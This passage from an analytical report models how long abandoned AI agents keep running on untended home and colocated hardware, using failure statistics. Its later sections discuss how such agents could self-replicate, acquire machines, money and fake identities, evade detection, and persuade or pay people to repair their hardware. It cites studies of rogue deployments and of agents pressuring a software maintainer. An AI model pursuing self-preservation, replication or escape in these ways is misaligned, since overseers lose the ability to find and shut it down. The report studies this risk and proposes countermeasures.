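If the owner lived alone and relatives settle the estate within a year, power loss ends nearly nine in ten runs on a correctly configured home machine. Better parts would make almost no difference, because the average desktop in this situation would run for 11.3 months and one whose hardware never failed would run for 12.

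A desktop that can't restart by itself usually stops before the utility cuts its power, unless the cutoff comes within about five months. A colocated server is the machine most likely to still be running when its owner's money runs out. Even if an account held enough to pay the fee for ten years, slightly more than half of these servers would still be running when the account was empty.

Spreading the deadlines over several months would make the drop in survival more gradual but leave most of the conclusions unchanged, because few machines fail within a few months of any given date.

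### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how much each input matters for the home desktop, changing one at a time and keeping the others at their central values. The desktop's median life with wear-out is 5.1 years.

| Input | Favorable value | Median life | Unfavorable value | Median life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the power is cut | No cutoff | 5.1 years | 3 months | 3 months |
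| Restart failure probability, p | 1% | 7.6 years | 100% | 5 months |
| Outages per year, with p = 5% | 0.25 (Vienna) | 7.7 years | 17 (Puerto Rico) | 9 months |
| Graphics card's hazard rate | 1% | 5.4 years | 5% | 4.2 years |
| Other parts' hazard rate | 1% | 5.4 years | 5% | 4.2 years |
| Drive's hazard rate | 1% | 5.3 years | 3% | 4.6 years |
| Characteristic life for wear-out | 17 years | 5.3 years | 10 years | 4.9 years |

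The top three inputs can each change the median lifetime by a factor of ten or more, while none of the others changes it by more than about a third. If somebody stays in the home and keeps paying the electricity bill, the probability p that the machine fails to restart has the largest effect. Even among machines that usually restart, raising p from 1 to 20 percent cuts the median from 7.6 years to just under two.

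The factors that affect the result most tend to have the weakest evidence. Backblaze has recorded thousands of drive failures a year, and its quarterly failure rate still varies, from 1.13 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Backblaze, 2026) to 1.73 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That difference would change the desktop's median by only about two months. No comparable measurements exist for p, which could plausibly change the result by years.

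Wear-out affects the desktop's chance of lasting ten years more than the early failure rate of any single part does. That chance is 24 percent with a characteristic life of 17 years and 10 percent with one of 10 years. Raising the drive's early failure rate from 1 to 3 percent lowers it only from about 18 to 14 percent.

Wear-out also matters more for the colocated server, because so few outages reach it. The server's median life rises from 8 to 12 years as the characteristic life rises from 10 to 17 years, but only from 9.5 to 10.8 years as the drive's failure rate falls from 3 percent to 1 percent. A server that never restarts by itself would still have a median life of only 4.5 years.

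These comparisons change one input at a time, but some inputs tend to go together. An owner who sets up automatic restarts carefully may also choose a good power supply and keep the machine somewhere cool. A neglected machine might have a high p, old parts and heavy dust. Lifespans would then vary more than these comparisons suggest.

### Duplicate parts that nobody replaces

A second copy of a part helps only until one copy fails, because nobody will replace it. At Backblaze's 2025 failure rate, λ is 0.0136 a year, so the chance that a single drive fails within five years is

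1 − e^(−0.0136 × 5) = 6.6%.

If two mirrored drives fail independently, the chance that both fail within five years is 0.066², or 0.4 percent. Backblaze's failure rates by age suggest that about 21 percent of single drives fail within ten years, which makes the chance of losing both drives 0.21², or about 4 percent. The pair's advantage over a single drive shrinks with time because more pairs are already down to one drive.

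Two drives in the same computer rarely fail independently, however. They share a power supply, so one surge can destroy both. They also share heat and vibration, and the owner often buys them together, so they may come from the same faulty batch. Backblaze says that because it buys drives in bulk, a bad model could make a large group fail at once. *Disk Failures in the Real World* also found significant correlation between failures.

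Faulty firmware is an even clearer example. If two of the Hewlett Packard Enterprise drives that failed after 32,768 hours had been mirrored and started on the same day, both would have failed at almost the same time. Consumer drives can have firmware problems too. Puget says it sells fewer Samsung drives than it did before a firmware problem with the 980 Pro, a popular consumer SSD.

A small amount of shared risk removes much of the benefit of a second drive. Suppose a tenth of the hazard comes from events that destroy both drives at once (an invented share). Those events have a 0.7 percent chance of stopping the pair within five years. From the remaining hazard, each drive has a 5.9 percent chance of failing in that time, and the chance that both fail is 0.35 percent. The total chance of losing both drives is about 1.0 percent, more than double the figure for independent drives.

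Mirroring may not save a file that the agent deletes or that a power cut leaves half written, because both drives can end up with the same damage. Some systems also won't start from a mirror with a missing drive until someone confirms it. On those systems, after one drive failed, the next power cut would stop the agent even if the other drive still worked.

Because drives cause few of the terminal failures, even perfect drive mirroring would extend a machine's life only slightly. Eliminating drive failures would raise the desktop's median life from 5.1 to 5.6 years and the server's from 10.5 to 11.5. A second power supply has a similarly limited effect on the server. At a failure rate of 0.7 percent a year, one supply has a 3.4 percent chance of failing within five years. Two supplies have a 0.1 percent chance of both failing if their failures are independent, but once one fails, the other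 carries the whole load and runs hotter.

A complete second computer protects against more kinds of failure. Under constant central rates, one mini PC has a 58 percent chance of running for five years. If two mini PCs each run a copy of the agent and fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 82 percent. But two machines in the same house share every outage, including one caused by an unpaid electricity bill, and an owner usually sets them up the same way. If each outage stops either both or neither, the chance is only 67 percent.

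Keeping the second computer switched off until the first one fails could help more, since it would not use up its life while waiting. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a mean life of 30 months. The computer has a 45 percent chance of surviving a two-year mission, and a spare raises that to 81 percent. For the mini PC, the same formula,

S(t) = e^(−λt)(1 + λt),

gives 89 percent after five years. The formula assumes that something always switches the spare on and never fails itself. In a home, that job normally falls to the owner.

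### Comparison with volunteer computers

The estimates would be more convincing if somebody had followed a large group of home computers until they stopped. The closest record comes from volunteer computing. SETI@home, a project based at the University of California, Berkeley, used volunteers' spare computing time to search for radio signals from other civilizations. Volunteers installed a program called BOINC, which regularly contacted the project's server, and the server recorded the first and last contact from each computer, or host.

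In *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, Anderson and Fedak analyzed the project's hosts as of February 2006. Hosts that had been silent for at least a month averaged 91 days between first and last contact. BOINC was running 81 percent of the time on the average active host, so many of these computers were on for much of the day, as an agent's machine would be.

The 91-day average can't be compared directly with a median of five or six years, because it leaves out every host that was still active. Anderson and Fedak had only about ten months of historical data, so they could not have observed a long lifetime. A host's recorded life also ended if its owner reset BOINC, because the server then counted the same computer as a new host.

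A longer record gives a higher figure. In *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (2010), Heien, Kondo and Anderson studied 2.7 million SETI@home hosts between January 2006 and September 2010. They fitted a Weibull distribution to the hosts' lifetimes, with a shape of 0.58 and a scale of 135, presumably in days. Those values imply a median lifetime of about 72 days and a mean of about 213. Roughly 17 percent of hosts would remain after a year and 3 percent after three years, compared with 88 and 67 percent for the central desktop.

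Most of the gap is probably due to owners' choices. A volunteer could lose interest, uninstall BOINC, buy a new PC or object to the electricity bill, and the record would look the same as if the motherboard had died. The shape parameter supports this explanation. Hardware wearing out would push it above 1, but it was 0.58, which means that hosts became less likely to leave the longer they stayed, as would happen if many people tried the program briefly and a committed minority kept it for years.

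The fitted curve implies a yearly rate of departure at each age, which can be compared with the estimated failure rate of the parts. The comparison should leave out power cuts, because owners would normally have restarted their computers afterward. The central desktop's parts alone have a combined failure rate of 5.5 percent a year.

| Time since first contact | Hosts' rate of departure | Share that part failures would explain |
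|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 295% a year | 2% |
| 1 year | 103% a year | 5% |
| 3 years | 65% a year | 8% |

A rate above 100 percent a year means the typical host would leave in well under a year at that pace. On these estimates, more than nine in ten departures were not caused by broken parts. The record is therefore consistent with a hazard of 5.5 percent, but equally consistent with 2 or 20 percent. It mainly rules out extreme failure rates, because parts can't have failed more often than hosts left.

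Heien and colleagues also found that recently created hosts had shorter lifetimes on average. The method may partly explain this, since a host that joined in 2009 could have at most 20 months on record by September 2010. But computers with more memory and faster processors also tended to leave sooner, and the paper gives no clear reason.

The processor types in the record give another way to track machines, because resetting BOINC doesn't change them. Pentium 4 machines fell from 36.8 percent of active hosts in 2006 to 15.5 percent in 2010, a net decline of about 19 percent a year, while the total number of hosts stayed between about 300,000 and 350,000. Machines with AMD's Athlon XP, another chip from the early 2000s, fell from 12.3 to 2.5 percent, or about 33 percent a year. New volunteers with old PCs slowed both declines, and owners who upgraded sped them up, so neither figure is a failure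 rate.

Even so, roughly 8,000 Athlon XP machines, most of them probably at least five years old, were still active in 2010. Their owners could have repaired them, which nobody does for an untended machine, but the number still running suggests that a home PC's main parts can realistically last five years or more.

Microsoft's Project Natick is a better match for the server, because nobody could touch the machines under the sea. At the central rates and without outages, the server has a hazard rate of 3 percent a year, so about 6 percent of such servers would fail in the trial's 25 months. The trial lost 5.9 percent of its comparison servers on land but only 0.7 percent of the sealed servers under the sea. Even the low rates predict a 3 percent loss over the same period, so the central rates may be too pessimistic for young machines in clean, steady conditions. But the trial was too short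 to test the assumed characteristic life of 14 years, which affects the server's median life far more.

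## Whether hardware failure limits a population of abandoned agents

On the central estimates, only about a quarter of home mini PCs, and fewer desktops, would still be running after ten untended years. It is tempting to conclude that abandoned agents will die out without anyone doing anything about them. The argument has three premises:

1. Every machine eventually fails.
2. An abandoned agent cannot repair or replace its machine.
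3. The agent does not move or copy itself to another machine.

Every machine almost certainly fails eventually. The survival function S(t) falls toward zero if the cumulative hazard H(t) grows without limit, as it does when the hazard rate is constant, and faster when parts wear out. Some machines could run forever only if the hazard rate fell toward zero quickly enough for H(t) to level off, but aging capacitors and bearings make the rate rise.

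The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that no new agents join the population, but owners will keep dying and losing interest. If they abandon 1,000 agents a year (an invented figure) and each runs for five years on average, the number running settles at about 5,000. Hardware failure then limits the size of the population but doesn't end it. The argument works only for a closed group, such as the agents whose owners disappeared in 2026.

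### How a closed group declines

A group's half-life, the time in which half of its machines stop, equals the median life of one machine. At a constant hazard rate of 20 percent a year, which is between the central and high estimates for a home mini PC, the half-life is 3.5 years. A group of 1,000 machines falls to 500 after 3.5 years, 250 after seven and about 31 after 17.

The last machine stops much later. *A probabilistic proof of a binomial identity* (2016) explains the calculation with a room full of light bulbs that somebody switches on together. With N bulbs and a constant hazard rate λ, the first failure comes after 1/(Nλ) on average. The remaining bulbs are as good as new, because a constant hazard rate ignores age, so the next wait averages 1/((N − 1)λ). Adding all the waits gives the average time until the last bulb fails:

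T = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / λ ≈ (ln N + 0.58) / λ.

For 1,000 machines at λ = 0.2, the first failure comes after about two days on average and the last after 37 years. A similar formula in *Rateless Codes for Near-Perfect Load Balancing in Distributed Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2018) gives the average time of any failure in the sequence. The 990th comes after 23 years, so ten or fewer machines are running for more than a third of the 37 years.

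The 37-year figure is unrealistic for a mini PC without repairs because it assumes that a 30-year-old machine is no more likely to fail than a new one. A Weibull distribution with a scale of 8 years and a shape of 3 (illustrative values) accounts for wear-out. Its half-life is 7.1 years, twice as long as with a constant failure rate, but the last of 1,000 machines stops after 15 or 16 years.

| Machines at the start | Average time until the last one stops, constant 20% a year | With wear-out (scale 8 years, shape 3) |
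|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 7 years |
| 10 | 15 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 26 years | 14 years |
| 1,000 | 37 years | 16 years |
| 1,000,000 | 72 years | 19 years |

With wear-out, the size of the group hardly matters. A million machines last about four years longer than a thousand.

The central estimates for whole machines give similar results. Among 1,000 home desktops, the last would stop after about 18 years, compared with 21 for mini PCs and 22 for colocated servers. The servers' half-life is more than four years longer than the mini PCs', but the last server would run only a little over a year longer than the last mini PC, because both are assumed to have the same characteristic life. All three figures are well beyond the ages that failure records cover.

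### The oldest survivors

A few unusually durable machines determine when a group dies out, so the average lifespan is a poor guide. Suppose one machine in 100 has a Weibull scale of 16 years, perhaps because it has good capacitors and sits in a cool, dry room. The average life across all 1,000 machines rises only from 7.1 to 7.2 years, but the last machine now stops after about 22 years.

Researchers can estimate the population's half-life from thousands of recorded hardware failures. Estimating when the last agent will stop requires guessing about the most durable 1 percent of machines, because failure records end too early to show how common such long-lasting machines are.

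The last few working machines matter mainly if the agents can copy themselves, because a single survivor could then start a new population. If the agents stay where they are, ten survivors out of 1,000 can do little more than send reports to people who no longer read them.

### Failures that strike many machines at once

These calculations assume that machines fail independently, but a regional power cut can stop many at once. Suppose 1,000 machines that never restart by themselves are in places with 1.5 outages a year. If their outages are independent, the last machine stops after about five years on average. If they share one grid and every outage reaches all of them, they all stop at the first one, after eight months on average.

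A shared cause of failure makes the number of survivors much harder to predict, though the expected number stays the same. After eight months, about 370 of the independent machines would still be running. On the shared grid, there is a 37 percent chance that all 1,000 are running and a 63 percent chance that none are. *On the Expectations of Maxima of Sets of Independent Random Variables* (2009) similarly notes that spare parts add nothing to an assembly's expected life if all parts of that type fail at the same moment.

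A regional outage is much less dangerous to machines that usually restart. If each machine has an independent 5 percent chance of staying off, a blackout that reaches all 1,000 leaves about 50 off. The outage is more serious if many of the machines share a setup that keeps them from restarting, such as Mac minis that all wait for a FileVault password.

A faulty model of drive or graphics card could also stop many machines within a few weeks, as the Hewlett Packard Enterprise firmware fault might have done, but it would end the population early only if almost every machine had it. If a defect stopped 300 of the 1,000 machines early on, the last of the other 700 would still run for about 15 years under the Weibull assumptions, three months less than the last of the full group. If the defect stopped 990, the last of the remaining ten would run for 11 years on average.

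### Agents that obtain new machines

The decline looks very different if agents can copy themselves to other machines. Suppose each agent obtains new machines at a rate of r per year and puts a working copy on each. If machines fail at a constant rate λ, the expected number after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((r − λ)t).

The population grows if r is greater than λ and shrinks if r is smaller. At λ = 0.2 per year, each agent needs only one new machine every five years, on average, to keep the population steady.

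| New machines per agent per year | Expected number after 10 years, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135 |
| 0.1 | 368 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 2,718 |
| 0.5 | About 20,000 |

Wear-out changes the threshold only slightly. In general, the population grows if an agent obtains more than one new machine during an average machine's life. With the Weibull values used above, the threshold is one new machine every seven years.

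A small population can die out by chance even when the copying rate r exceeds the failure rate λ. At r = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, a single agent's line has a λ/r, or two-thirds, probability of dying out, because its first machine may fail before the agent has made a copy. For ten independent agents, the probability that all ten lines die out is (2/3)^10, or less than 2 percent.

Copies are also lost when people shut them down. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a similar condition for this in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, that copies must appear faster than people take them down. To outpace both kinds of loss, r has to exceed λ plus the rate of removal. If companies found and removed each copy after an average of three months, the removal rate would be 4 a year, and an agent would need 4.2 new machines a year to keep up. Hardware failure would account for less than 5 percent of the losses.

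Hardware failure limits agents that stay on one machine but has little effect on agents that can copy themselves to other machines. An agent can also avoid the limit, without adding to the population, by moving to a new computer before its old one fails.

### Whether agents can acquire computers

Most abandoned agents would probably stay where they are, if only because nobody asked them to do anything else. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's default instructions tell the agent not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resource acquisition. But an owner can delete those instructions, as the researchers did for their experiment, and a model may not always follow them.

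The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models could copy themselves if they tried, using simplified versions of the necessary steps. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on a set of 11 tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves to the new computers and keeping access to them. AISI judged them "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

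A model that completed each of four independent steps 60 percent of the time would complete the whole sequence only 13 percent of the time. But an agent that needs one new machine every five years could fail several times before succeeding. Its prospects depend less on its success rate than on the consequences of a failed attempt. A 13 percent success rate is enough if a failure only wastes a few dollars, but even 60 percent may be too low if each failure has a good chance of leading someone to the agent.

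Assessments from 2026 are also cautious about how long copies would last. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and that they had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

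METR's finding doesn't transfer directly to an abandoned home agent. The agents it studied worked inside AI companies, using their most capable models and with access to their systems. An agent on a mini PC in an empty house lacks that access, although nobody is monitoring it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once an agent starts replicating outside the infrastructure it was launched on, there is no single off switch.

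### Money, identity and detection

One objection to the growth calculation is that r is close to zero in practice, because an agent needs money to get a machine, an identity to open accounts, and a way to avoid being caught.

Paying for hardware is the smallest part of the problem. If a mini PC costs $600 (an invented price) and lasts five years, replacing it costs $10 a month. Access to a hosted model can cost far more, as with Cadwell's bill of a few hundred dollars a month. Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding if its expected revenue at least equals its total costs, including model use, tools, computing, payment fees and failed attempts.

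There is little evidence that agents can pass this test. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Models have improved since, so the current figure is probably higher. Qu and colleagues conclude that no fully self-sustaining agents exist yet, but point out that an agent could survive on one profitable niche without being good at every kind of work.

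Masumori and colleagues ran six agents built on OpenClaw for about 12 weeks. To give the agents a reason to earn money, they treated an empty budget as death. No agent earned enough to keep running before its starting money ran out, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. One agent later sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, a third of a day's allowance.

Copying without an income can shorten the time a population lasts. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated programs that rent their own servers, distribute freely licensed videos and start new servers when they have money to spare. One program began with €10,000 and no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and its last server shut down on day 153. The servers ran for a combined 3,061 days, so the same money would have kept a single server running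 for more than eight years.

In a second simulation, in which the programs had income, about 40 to 80 servers were running for most of the 510 days. The programs started 268 servers and lost 190. Their spending on rent implies about 75 server-years of operation, so they started about 3.6 servers and lost about 2.5 per server-year. They lost these servers because they ran out of money, at more than 12 times the hazard rate of 0.2 used above for hardware. But Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the minimum needed for survival, partly to make up for payments that the simulation dropped. The result shows that a fleet can sustain itself if it has plenty of money, but the simulation did not test whether the fleet could earn that money.

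The servers in the simulated fleet also shared a weakness, because they all installed software updates from one source without checking who had written them. A single faulty or hostile update could have stopped them all. Copies of the same agent would often share weaknesses, even if they ran on many different machines.

Identity checks are a harder obstacle than the price of a computer. Masumori and colleagues found that sign-up procedures, phone verification and bot-detection tests repeatedly blocked their agents, so people had to create accounts for them. An abandoned agent may have an advantage because it may already have access to its dead owner's email, saved payment card and cloud account. That access would last only until the card expired or an executor closed the accounts.

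Agents can also invent identities where nobody checks them carefully. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI found agents in its tests had created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. Fooling a volunteer is easier than passing a bank's identity check, but the incident weakens any argument that relies on agents being unable to pose as people.

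An agent that does the same small tasks every day on a mini PC attracts little attention, which is one reason it might run for years. An agent that tries to spread is easier to detect, because opening accounts, renting servers and moving money leave traces with companies that have reasons to look for fraud. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated computing purchases and requiring proof that a person is involved in sensitive transactions. These measures could both lower r and raise the removal rate.

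### Paying or persuading someone to make repairs

An agent can escape its hardware's limits without spreading if it can get someone to repair its machine. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks. If repairs fixed half of the faults that would otherwise be terminal, a hazard rate of 20 percent a year would fall to 10 percent, and the half-life would double to 6.9 years. If they fixed nine in ten, the half-life would be 35 years, as long as the repairs also replaced parts that were wearing out.

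A repair is probably easier to arrange in a data center than in a home. Many colocation companies have technicians who will replace a drive for a fee, and the request would come from an existing customer's account. In an empty house, somebody has to let the technician in. A visitor might also ask where the owner is, and the answer could lead someone to unplug the machine.

Persuading someone to make a repair may cost an agent less than hiring someone. A relative who receives a polite message about a failing fan might replace it, especially if they value the agent as a reminder of the person who set it up. With someone willing to do this, the machine would no longer be untended. The people running OpenLife repaired failures and made changes that their agents asked for, but they were researchers who wanted the agents to continue.

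The agent also has to ask for help before the machine fails. It could act on a drive's warnings or a rising temperature, but if the power supply fails suddenly, it can't send a message. A second agent on another computer could notice that the first had stopped responding and call for help. The OpenLife agents designed a similar procedure, in which the group must agree that one agent's host has failed before an encrypted copy of that agent may move elsewhere.
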